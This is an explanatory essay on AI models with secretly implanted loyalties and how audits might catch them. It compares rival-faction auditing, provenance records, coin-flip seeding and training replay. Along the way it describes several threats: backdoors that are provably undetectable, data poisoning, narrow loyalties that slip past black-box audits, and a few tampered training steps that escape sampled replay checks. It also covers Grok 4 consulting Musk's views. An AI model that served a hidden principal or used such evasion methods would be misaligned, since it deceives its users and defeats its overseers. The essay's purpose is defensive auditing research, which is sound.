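# Whether auditor incentives matter if implanted AI loyalties cannot be detected

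## Hidden loyalties, rival auditors and what an audit needs to succeed

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance one actor's interests and hidden this from its users, operators and auditors. That actor is called the principal. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, name a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible principals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers executives at leading AI projects the most likely principals, and compares a secretly loyal model to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A compromised model can operate on a larger scale than a spy, because it can run as a whole workforce of copies.

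Governments already rely on such models. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public for background research, memo drafts and bill summaries. Even a slight bias in that work would reach lawmakers through many offices at once.

One proposed safeguard is the rival-faction audit, in which the inspection team includes people from opposed political camps, each with reason to expose a loyalty to the other. The proposal assumes that auditors miss loyalties largely because they would rather not find them. But cryptographers have proved that some hidden mechanisms in machine-learning models are undetectable by any feasible inspection, however motivated the inspector is. How much rival auditors help therefore depends on what stops audits from succeeding.

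### What separates a loyalty from a bias or a backdoor

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sorts models' hidden aims by origin (inserted by an attacker or developed by accident in training) and by content (loyalty to a specific principal or something else). A secret loyalty must be deliberately implanted, have an identifiable beneficiary and be kept secret. If a developer publishes an instruction that its model should favour the company, the loyalty is overt, and Kwon and colleagues expect that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it.

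The condition about origin can be hard to apply. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This habit is a secret loyalty only if someone planted it, and the model's answers alone may not be enough to tell whether it was planted or arose unintentionally.

Ordinary political bias is the easiest related problem to distinguish from a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats systematic ideological bias, such as a general warmth towards the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because it shows up consistently. Evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions, but they cannot easily agree on the neutral answer against which to measure the bias. A secret loyalty raises the narrower factual question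 of whether the model treats one actor's interests as special and whether somebody arranged for it to do so.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour in response to a particular input or situation, called the trigger, and leaves it normal otherwise. In the standard case, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the resulting behaviour in advance. For instance, a coding model might write sound software unless its input contains a particular phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. An auditor who happens to find the phrase can confirm the backdoor by running the input and reading the output, but until then the model appears normal.

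With a full secret loyalty, the attacker gives the model a goal and leaves it to decide when and how to act. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must then be able to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice opportunities, judge whether acting would risk discovery, and choose an act that fits the situation. There may be no fixed trigger for an auditor to find. The auditor can instead check the plausible principals (states, large companies, powerful individuals, AI developers), which form a long but finite list, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. Checking each principal takes a lot of work, though, because a single response that favours a politician proves very little, and the auditor has to separate steady favouritism from noise across many kinds of situation.

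### How widely a loyalty acts, and how freely

Loyalties vary enough that a method that works against one may be useless against another. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to classify them. Activation breadth ranges from a trigger the attacker defined to the model's own continuous assessment of context. Action breadth ranges from one act specified in advance to whatever act the model judges most useful to the principal.

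A loyalty at the low end of both scales is a backdoor with a beneficiary. At the high end of both, the model looks for opportunities in any situation and chooses its own actions. This is a broad loyalty, while a narrow loyalty acts only under specific conditions. A loyalty can also be low on one scale and high on the other. For example, a password might activate a model that then plans freely for its principal. This loyalty is still narrow, because it acts only after the password is entered. Until then, the auditor faces the same search problem as with any backdoor.

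For research, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned openly available language models (trained them further on chosen examples) to encourage users towards extreme harmful acts that favoured a particular politician. The models did so only when the user had shown extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved as standard assistants. Lamerton and Roger call a loyalty narrow if outputs that favour the principal become measurably more probable than in the original model under the activation condition, but not outside it. An auditor who samples only conversations that don't meet the condition will therefore see no measurable sign of the loyalty.

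Broad loyalties are more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought that models might gain them soon. They also say that the same method of attack may produce either a backdoor or a broad loyalty, depending mainly on how capable the model is. On their account, poisoned training data that produces a crude bias today could produce much more strategic behavior in a later system.

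### What the auditor may examine

An audit's chances of success also depend on the auditor's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access, three of which matter here.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An auditor who suspects the model is loyal to a certain senator could repeatedly request the same briefing about her and about a comparable colleague, then compare the answers. This catches favouritism that appears in ordinary requests, but it misses favouritism that appears only under a condition the auditor did not think to include, and no auditor can try every possible input.

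With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it works. This lets the auditor check whether the model processes the senator's name differently from her colleague's, even where the two briefings read alike. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which sometimes brings out dormant behaviour.

Training-process access covers how the developer made the model, including the training data, code, logs and random numbers. An auditor with this access can search the training data for the examples that taught the model to favour the senator. In an exercise that Anthropic, an AI developer, ran with a deliberately planted objective, the successful teams identified the objective by finding the small subset of training data behind it. Casper and colleagues have a similar category, "outside-the-box" access, which also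 includes documentation and deployment details. Forethought asks for more technical detail, including the code that generated the training data and the history of changes to that code. It argues that inserting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces there.

These kinds of access have no fixed order. A company could hand over its training records but refuse to let the auditor query the model, or release the weights but keep the data private. The second case is harder for an auditor looking for hidden loyalties, because a model's weights don't include a record of who shaped them or why.

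### The case for choosing opponents

Suppose a developer selects and pays its own inspector. If nine in ten inspection firms are strict and one is lenient, the developer can hire the lenient one, and the strictness of the others protects nobody. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes the familiar pattern in human auditing, where firms want favourable findings and auditors want future work. An inspector in that position can, without being dishonest, stop after the routine tests, read an odd result as noise, and sign off.

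Government inspectors have a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours an AI company or a foreign power, but none to look for hidden objectives that favour the executive branch. It argues that every institution currently in a position to evaluate frontier models for the government is part of that branch. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own audit agency.

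That remedy makes the evaluator independent of one suspect. A rival-faction audit also recruits the suspect's opponents. In its simplest form, two parties compete for power and the audit team includes people from each. If the loyalty serves a leader of one party, team members from the other have a strong reason to find and publish it. Nobody has to know beforehand whom the model serves, as long as, for every principal worth worrying about, someone on the team would gain from the exposure.

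The last condition is hard to meet. The principal Forethought considers most likely, a company executive, may not be aligned with either party. Both parties might then want the loyalty exposed, but their rivalry would give them no extra motive to expose it, because neither would gain an advantage over the other.

Forum AI says in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that it has assembled a bipartisan team of experts to help evaluate models on politically sensitive topics. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns slant in answers that anyone can read. It is little evidence of how well such a team would detect a hidden loyalty in a model whose ordinary answers show no slant.

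### The two factors

Accounting research offers a useful way to lay out the disagreement. One of the two most cited definitions of audit quality, as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng report in *Measuring Audit Quality*, comes from DeAngelo (1981): the joint probability that auditors both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. For secret loyalties it helps to divide the probability a little differently, and to put everything that depends on willingness on one side:

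P(exposure) = *m* × *d*

Here *m* is the chance that the auditors search hard and report truthfully, and *d* is the chance that such a search succeeds, given the methods and access at hand. In the formula, a half-hearted or dishonest audit has no chance of exposing a hidden loyalty. That is slightly too strict, since a lazy inspector can stumble on one and an employee can leak it, but it keeps the comparison clear.

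An invented example shows how these factors interact. Suppose a hand-picked inspector has a 20% chance of searching hard and reporting truthfully, and a rival team has a 90% chance. If a hard search succeeds nine times in ten, switching to the rival team raises the chance of exposure from 18% to 81%. If a hard search succeeds one time in a hundred, the same switch raises it from 0.2% to 0.9%. If a hard search cannot succeed at all, neither auditor exposes anything, and the switch only makes the audit more adversarial, at public expense.

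A binding constraint is the factor that currently limits the result, so improving any other factor changes little. The formula gives a simple test for it. Perfect motives would add (1 − *m*)*d* to the chance of exposure, and perfect methods would add *m*(1 − *d*). The first gain is larger exactly when *d* is larger than *m*, so it is better to repair the scarcer factor first. Banerjee and Aarne regard ordinary ideological bias as straightforward to detect and say that the main bottleneck is institutional, which fits the case where willingness is scarce. A backdoor that no feasible method can detect is the opposite extreme.

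The reason *d* is low matters. A search may fail because nobody has yet built the right tool, in which case time and money can help. It may also fail because any method that could succeed would need an infeasible amount of computation. More effort of the same kind would then do nothing, though a different kind of access might help. The value of *d* also depends on the loyalty. With the same model and auditors, it can be high for a crude, broad favouritism and close to zero for a narrow loyalty with a well-chosen trigger.

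The product also misleads if motive raises *d* as well as *m*. A hostile auditor may guess the right principal sooner, and Lamerton and Roger found that detection improved once auditors knew the principal, though it stayed low overall. Opponents may also fight harder for access to the training data, or pay for better tools. If *d* rises with *m*, the product rises with *m* at a rate of *d* plus *m* times the rate at which *d* rises, and the second term can be the larger one. Multiplying today's values of *d* and *m* would then undervalue rival auditors. But where *d* is zero because no feasible method exists, a stronger motive can't raise it.

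The formula doesn't account for false alarms, in which auditors report a clean model as loyal to someone. A partisan who searches hard also has a reason to report a loyalty whether or not it exists, so rivalry can raise the effort in *m* but weaken the truthfulness.

One view of these factors puts willingness first, because an auditor who doesn't want to find a loyalty will miss even one that current methods could reveal. But if no feasible method can detect a loyalty, the most hostile auditor will do no better than the most lenient. Another view therefore accepts that inspecting a finished model may fail, and proposes that rival auditors instead oversee the model's development, while they can still inspect the data, code and random numbers.

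## An inspector with no wish to find a loyalty will not find one

The people best placed to implant a loyalty often have power over the inspection too. An executive who can order changes to a model's training can usually choose the company's auditor. An official whose agency tests models may benefit from a loyalty the tests overlook. The case for putting willingness to look first starts from this overlap, because better detection tools do little for an audit if its sponsor would rather not find a loyalty.

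### When the suspect controls the inspection

The Foundation for American Innovation sees a conflict of interest in the executive branch. That conflict extends to the agencies the foundation expects to test models for other loyalties, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The government also classifies its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check which loyalties the agencies tested for.

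The executive branch also has leverage over the companies that would implant a loyalty. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for the chips that training requires, and other agencies decide on antitrust cases and on which products the government may buy. An official might never have to ask for a loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what the regulator wants. The Foundation adds that the access officials get when they evaluate a model lets them shape its behaviour as well as verify it.

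Its precedent comes from the pandemic, when Biden White House officials pressed social media platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing without ruling on the merits. The episode is good evidence that officials pressure companies they regulate, but weaker evidence about secret loyalties, because much of the pressure was public and nobody had to hide anything inside a product.

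Most of this argument is about opportunity. The Foundation gives no instance of an agency overlooking a loyalty to the executive, though we would expect no known cases whether none existed or nobody had looked. Its claim that the executive has no incentive to look is also a little too strong. When the presidency changes parties, so does control of the agencies, and the new administration would gain from exposing a model that its predecessor had made loyal to itself. But a loyalty could influence years of memos, or the election itself, before the other party took over the testing.

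Moving the evaluator to Congress helps less when the president's party controls both chambers. In another version of the commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical questions. That office would have the same weakness unless the minority party had some say in what it tested.

Dillingham and his co-authors also state the premise on which the position depends, which is that tools for this kind of evaluation already exist but no evaluator uses them to check for loyalties to executive officials. Yet both versions of the commentary cite Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective, in which the team that could only query the model failed to find it. Most third-party auditors have no more access than that team did. A congressional evaluator with black-box access would be in the same situation, even with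 ideal motives.

Inside a company, the suspect may control the inspection even more completely. Forethought describes a chief executive who has AI systems do the development work and make the next generation of models loyal, with few human staff left to notice. Forethought would not trust the internal audits of a project far ahead of the others, partly because the AI systems carrying them out might share the loyalty. It recommends independent auditors to limit conflicts of interest, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It has more confidence in safeguards that no leader can undo alone, such as the terms of a government contract. It also thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if an easy chance came up.

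A company's leaders can limit an unfriendly auditor too. They can withhold the model's internals and training data on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property, and their own AI systems may be much more capable than the auditor's tools. They can therefore lower both terms of *m* × *d*, the chance that anyone searches hard and the chance that a hard search succeeds. If companies refuse outsiders full access, Forethought would have internal teams audit with greater access and external auditors with less. The internal teams would then have the most access to the model but the weakest motive to find anything.

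### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The effect of motives on an audit is easiest to see where someone else can check the auditor's findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid themselves. The regulator certified the auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and let no firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when the work cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

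For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced repeat measurements, or back-checks, of a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

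Late in the second year, without warning the auditors, the researchers had the colleges back-check some plants still under the old terms. At those plants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it.

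The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. As a rough estimate from the paper's figures, auditors told the regulator of about 35 violations for every 100 that the back-checks found under the old terms, and about 86 under the new terms. This is close to a pure change in *m*, because a competent auditor who took the samples would almost certainly find the pollution.

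Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and those firms reported more pollution at plants under the new terms than at the others.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants audited under the old terms, mainly because of lower concentrations in waste water, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They presume that plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports.

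This is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit despite certification and rotation rules. It is much weaker evidence about audits in which the auditors lack a reliable test. In Gujarat the auditors and the back-checkers used the same standard procedures, and the procedures worked. The uncertainty was whether an auditor would take the sample and report the number. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for secret loyalties. If a second team repeats an AI audit with the same tools and also finds nothing, the model may be clean or the tools may be inadequate. If the tools are inadequate, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward both teams for missing the same thing.

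A regulator could come closer to the Gujarat design by planting loyalties in test models, mixing those models with the real ones, and paying auditors according to what they found. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract of this type, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports the change. In AI audits, such a scheme would expose lazy and dishonest inspectors, but it would measure their skill only on the kinds of loyalty the regulator knew how to plant.

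The reformed auditors in Gujarat were also neutral. Nobody recruited the plants' competitors or the people living downstream, and most of the false reporting disappeared anyway. The experiment therefore supports making auditors independent of the client, but it didn't test whether opponents would do better still. It also doesn't support changing only who picks the auditor, because the researchers introduced the new terms as a package and cannot separate their effects. They argue, however, that random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

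### Grok 4 and the searches anyone could see

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4, the model mentioned earlier that consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting the behaviour first. He found that 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views. In *Grok* (2025), the independent AI researcher Willison traces the discovery to another user, whose observation passed through several people before Howard took it up. Willison bought a month's subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt.

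These people had black-box access, but the product also displayed a running account of the model's reasoning and searches. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict, he could watch it search the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes another comment from the displayed reasoning, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

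So the model did not conceal what it was doing. It would also recite its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which did not mention Musk. The behaviour was also inconsistent. In one run reported by another user, the model searched for its own earlier statements and chose the other side of the conflict. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and compared the arguments at length.

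xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. When users asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it had also said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Willison, too, thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. Outsiders had little to check this against, because xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers describe a model's training and testing. If the explanation is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, since nobody had planted one.

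The case gives the willingness view some support. Within about two days of the release, a few curious people with a cheap subscription found something that the developer had either failed to notice or failed to fix (xAI's statement didn't specify which). But the evidence was visible to anyone who looked, as it was with the waste water in Gujarat. If the searches had been hidden, users would still have had the list of citations, but if both had been hidden, they would have had only some answers that leaned Musk's way, which ordinary political bias could also produce.

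### Who hires the auditors now

Under the main US arrangement of 2026, AI companies hire their own auditors. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to verify them, third-party auditors to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the audit reports. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

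This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the plants also hired their own auditors. It may be weaker in one respect, because the Gujarat reports went to the regulator, whereas Baker Botts mentions review only by the company's own board. The auditors assess controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. An auditor could examine all of these conscientiously without checking whether the model has an implanted loyalty.

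People who sell audits have objected to the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to keep those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both critics could gain from rules that shut out cheaper competitors, but the worry about undercutting fits the evidence from Gujarat, where competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

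California has begun to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the first bill, written before it became law, a state agency would designate organisations with demonstrated expertise.

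Designation and registration can exclude unqualified firms, but they don't by themselves stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the list. Gujarat's auditors were certified too. A state agency would come much closer to the reform that succeeded there if it assigned auditors from the registry, paid them from a common fund and had someone repeat part of their work.

### What a lab could truthfully say

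The Foundation expects independent evaluation to prevent loyalties as well as catch them. It says in its commentary that a lab under pressure to insert a backdoor would have "a truthful reply that inserting one is not possible without detection". Dillingham and colleagues make a broader claim, that the company can credibly say any hidden objective would be detected.

As worded, both replies would be false. The cryptographers' proofs contradict them for at least some backdoors, however independent the evaluator is. Even without the proofs, the claim would be premature, because auditors often missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted. The Foundation itself says that hidden objectives are difficult to catch after the fact.

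The Foundation's sentence is about backdoors, where the proofs apply most directly. A lab might have better grounds for saying that evaluators would notice a broad loyalty, because the model would favour its principal in many situations, giving them more chances to catch it.

A lab could honestly give a weaker reply, saying that independent evaluators will examine the weights and training data for loyalties to the official and that it cannot promise to keep one hidden. That may often be enough. An official who asks for a loyalty risks a scandal, and even a modest chance of exposure could deter someone with a career to lose. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution even though the reformed auditors still let some violations through. Regular evaluation would also make a lab more conspicuous if it later shut the evaluators out, which is one reason the Foundation wants independent researchers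 to start testing commercial models now, before Congress acts.

The weaker reply would not deter a principal who knew about undetectable backdoors and asked for one. The lab could still refuse, and an employee could still disclose the scheme, but the lab could no longer argue that evaluators would make it fail. Evaluation might then discourage crude loyalties and leave only the best-hidden ones worth requesting. Labs that made the stronger claim anyway would add to the danger, because government offices might take a clean report as proof that a model has no backdoor, when it shows only that the evaluators didn't find one.

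## Rivals should oversee how the model is made

Even if no feasible inspection can find a backdoor in a finished model, people who controlled the training might have stopped someone from planting it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that are provably undetectable even with white-box access. To plant one, the attacker runs the standard training algorithm faithfully on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers.

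Developers normally use random numbers as the starting values of a network's weights. In the simple networks that Goldwasser and colleagues study, the first layer keeps its starting values and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the first layer from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and can exploit the pattern with a piece of secret information called the backdoor key. No efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem) can tell these numbers from normally drawn ones unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false, so the auditor has to control where the numbers come from rather than inspect them afterwards.

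Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The auditor can supply the random numbers, or the developer can prove that it sampled them properly. Several servers can also generate the numbers together with a coin-flipping protocol, as long as at least one server is honest.

If one auditor supplies the numbers, that auditor could plant the backdoor. An auditor who secretly worked for a principal could draw the numbers from the attacker's distribution and keep the key, and the developer would have no way to notice. A proof from the developer avoids this, but producing it takes considerably more computation than honest training. Joint generation fails if all the participants collude, so rivals are a good choice because they are unlikely to do so.

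### Flipping a coin with an opponent

Suppose the governing party's auditor, Grace, and the opposition's auditor, Omar, need a random bit (a 0 or a 1) that neither can control. If Grace announces a bit and Omar then announces another to combine with it, Omar can choose his to get the result he wants. A protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981 prevents this by making Grace commit to her bit, without revealing it, before Omar chooses his.

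1. Commit: Grace picks a bit *a* and a long random string *r*. She puts both through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any input into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint *c* = H(*a*, *r*). Omar cannot feasibly work out *a* from *c*, and Grace cannot feasibly find a different bit and string with the same fingerprint.
2. Reply: Omar, who has seen only *c*, picks a bit *b* and announces it.
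3. Reveal: Grace publishes *a* and *r*. Omar recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches *c*.
4. Combine: The result is *a* ⊕ *b*, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

One honest participant is enough to make the result random. Suppose Omar is honest and tosses a fair coin for *b*, while Grace cheats. She had to fix *a* before she saw *b*, so the two bits differ with probability one half whatever she chose. If Grace is the honest one, Omar has to choose *b* without knowing anything about *a*, so the probability is again one half.

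A training run needs more than one random bit. Software usually generates all the random numbers for a run from a seed, which is a short random string. Grace and Omar can agree on a 256-bit seed in a single round if each chooses 256 bits and they combine the two strings bit by bit. With more than two participants, everyone commits before anyone reveals, and the combined seed is still random if at least one participant honestly chose their string at random.

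If Grace and Omar collude, they can agree on *a* and *b* in advance to produce any seed they like, and the published record will look identical to that of an honest flip. If both inspectors worked for the same employer, the public would have little reason to rule this out. If they work for opposed parties, each party needs to trust only its own auditor, and voters who trust neither party need to believe only that the two didn't collude.

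Rival auditors also help here when the principal is someone, such as a company executive, whose exposure would give neither party an advantage over the other. An honest coin flip spoils the tampered random numbers no matter whom they were meant to serve, so nobody has to suspect the right principal. The executive could still bribe both auditors, but a deal with two opponents is harder to arrange and easier for one of them to betray.

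The protocol has a few gaps that the parties should close beforehand. Grace learns the result before Omar does, and she can refuse to reveal *a* if she dislikes it. If they then restart once, her chance of getting the bit she wants rises from one half to three quarters. That would hardly help someone who needs a whole layer of weights to fit a hidden pattern by luck, but a refusal should still count as a failed audit. The developer should also commit to its code and data before the flip, since it could otherwise adjust them to suit the seed. A participant with unlimited computing power could break the commitment, but the undetectable backdoors depend on similar limits to computing power, so the defence makes much the same assumption as the attack.

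### Constants that nobody explained

An honest participant also needs a source of random bits that the others can't predict. If Grace could predict the bits Omar's computer would produce, she could choose hers to get any seed she wanted. Omar could avoid this by tossing a coin 256 times, but people normally use software to generate random bits, and cryptographers have had good reason to distrust some of it.

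In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four random-number generators, one of which was Dual_EC_DRBG. Its output depends on two constants, and the standard did not explain where they came from. At a cryptography conference in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that a secret number could link the two constants. Anyone who knew that number could predict the generator's future output from a small sample.

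Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept the number as a key, and that no outsider could rule this out. They did not find the number themselves, which would have meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible, and they did not claim that the designers knew it.

Their warning had little immediate effect. RSA Security kept the generator as the default in its encryption toolkit, BSAFE, until 2013. That year, Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents, which the press took as confirmation that the agency had planted the backdoor. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, although no outsider had produced the key.

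The case is encouraging for people who oversee a process, because they can reject a design if its author could have kept a key, without proving that the author did. Cryptographers often avoid this suspicion by using constants that leave the designer little choice, such as the first digits of π. Digits starting millions of places into π would be less reassuring, since the designer might have tried many starting points to find one with a useful weakness. A developer that picks its own seed raises the same doubt, even if the seed looks innocent.

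The Dual_EC_DRBG case is less encouraging about timing, because institutions acted only after a leak, about six years after experts learned that a backdoor was possible. Dual_EC_DRBG also had only two suspicious constants, while the developer of a language model makes far more choices that outsiders cannot explain, most of them about data.

### Is the declared data the data used?

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for implanting a loyalty, and an honest coin flip doesn't prevent poisoning. Overseers therefore also need records of the data and some assurance that those records describe the actual training run.

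Banerjee and Aarne propose recording where and when each piece of web text was collected, and which model generated each piece of synthetic data. They would also log every filter and edit, keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and require several people to approve any change. Rival auditors could be among the approvers, so that neither side could alter the data without the other's knowledge. Training sets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the auditors could read only a small part of the data and would have to rely on automatic filters.

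These records show what is in the dataset, but a developer could show auditors a clean dataset and secretly add other documents during training. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights).

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods tests whether a given example was used in training by relying on a model's temporary overfitting to examples it has recently seen. Their procedures caught all the attacks then known from earlier work on proving that training took place.

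But evidence that a model was trained on the declared data doesn't show that it was trained on nothing else. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this objection in *Training Witnesses* and say that such statistical tests have low detection rates for added data. Added data is the case that matters most for a secret loyalty.

A stricter method is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. Until recently, rounding made this unreliable. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times. As a result, *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, a correct computation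 may not match its repetition bit for bit. An auditor who has to accept an approximate match also has to accept any tampering small enough to pass as rounding.

### Repeating the run

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026) removed the rounding problem by fixing the order of every operation. Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model this way and published the data, the code, a snapshot of the weights every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay any step on ordinary hardware, including Apple's chips, and check that the result matches exactly.

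No ordinary machine could feasibly replay the whole run alone, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each certify some of the steps. This would suit opposed camps, because each could check the steps it cared about without relying on the other's work. The software also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so if Grace and Omar had generated the seed, either could later recompute any random number in the run.

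The training took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors and cost about five times as much as an optimised version would have. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used roughly a tenth of the data behind a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests. These are the company's own figures. Gensyn describes the library that makes the operations reproducible as proprietary, and a hostile auditor would want to examine it before trusting a match.

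Liu and Sharma offer a cheaper approach. After each update, their software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain of records, so later edits would be detectable. It occasionally replays an update to check that the developer followed the declared procedure. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. If the ratios held for larger models, a run that normally cost $100 million would cost about $119 million with this method and $500 million with Gensyn's.

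The practical version of the system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, so the saving depends on Liu and Sharma's extra assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify that program. That is a lot to assume of an AI company whose chief executive may be the principal. The verifier also needs the model's initial weights, so joint coin-flipping would still be useful for producing them.

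Another way to save money is to replay only a sample of steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does this for outsourced fine-tuning. The company doing the work seals a record of every step and periodic snapshots before the auditor draws the steps to replay, because a company that knew the sample in advance could cheat on the other steps. The full design draws the sample using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values at regular intervals, but rival auditors could use their own coin flip. The prototype, tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, used random numbers generated locally after the sealing.

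Sampling works poorly against rare tampering. Ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of including a tampered step if there is only one, and about a 41% chance if there are ten. Replay can do somewhat better, because it starts from a snapshot and may pass through other steps before reaching the chosen one. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual statistics. The steps they selected included 9 of 15 with an altered learning rate, a setting that controls how far each update moves the weights, but only 1 of 15 where the company had skipped the update. The company also reports the statistics itself and can make them look smooth. A principal who needed only a few tampered steps would have a good chance of escaping detection, so auditors looking for loyalties would probably need to check the whole run.

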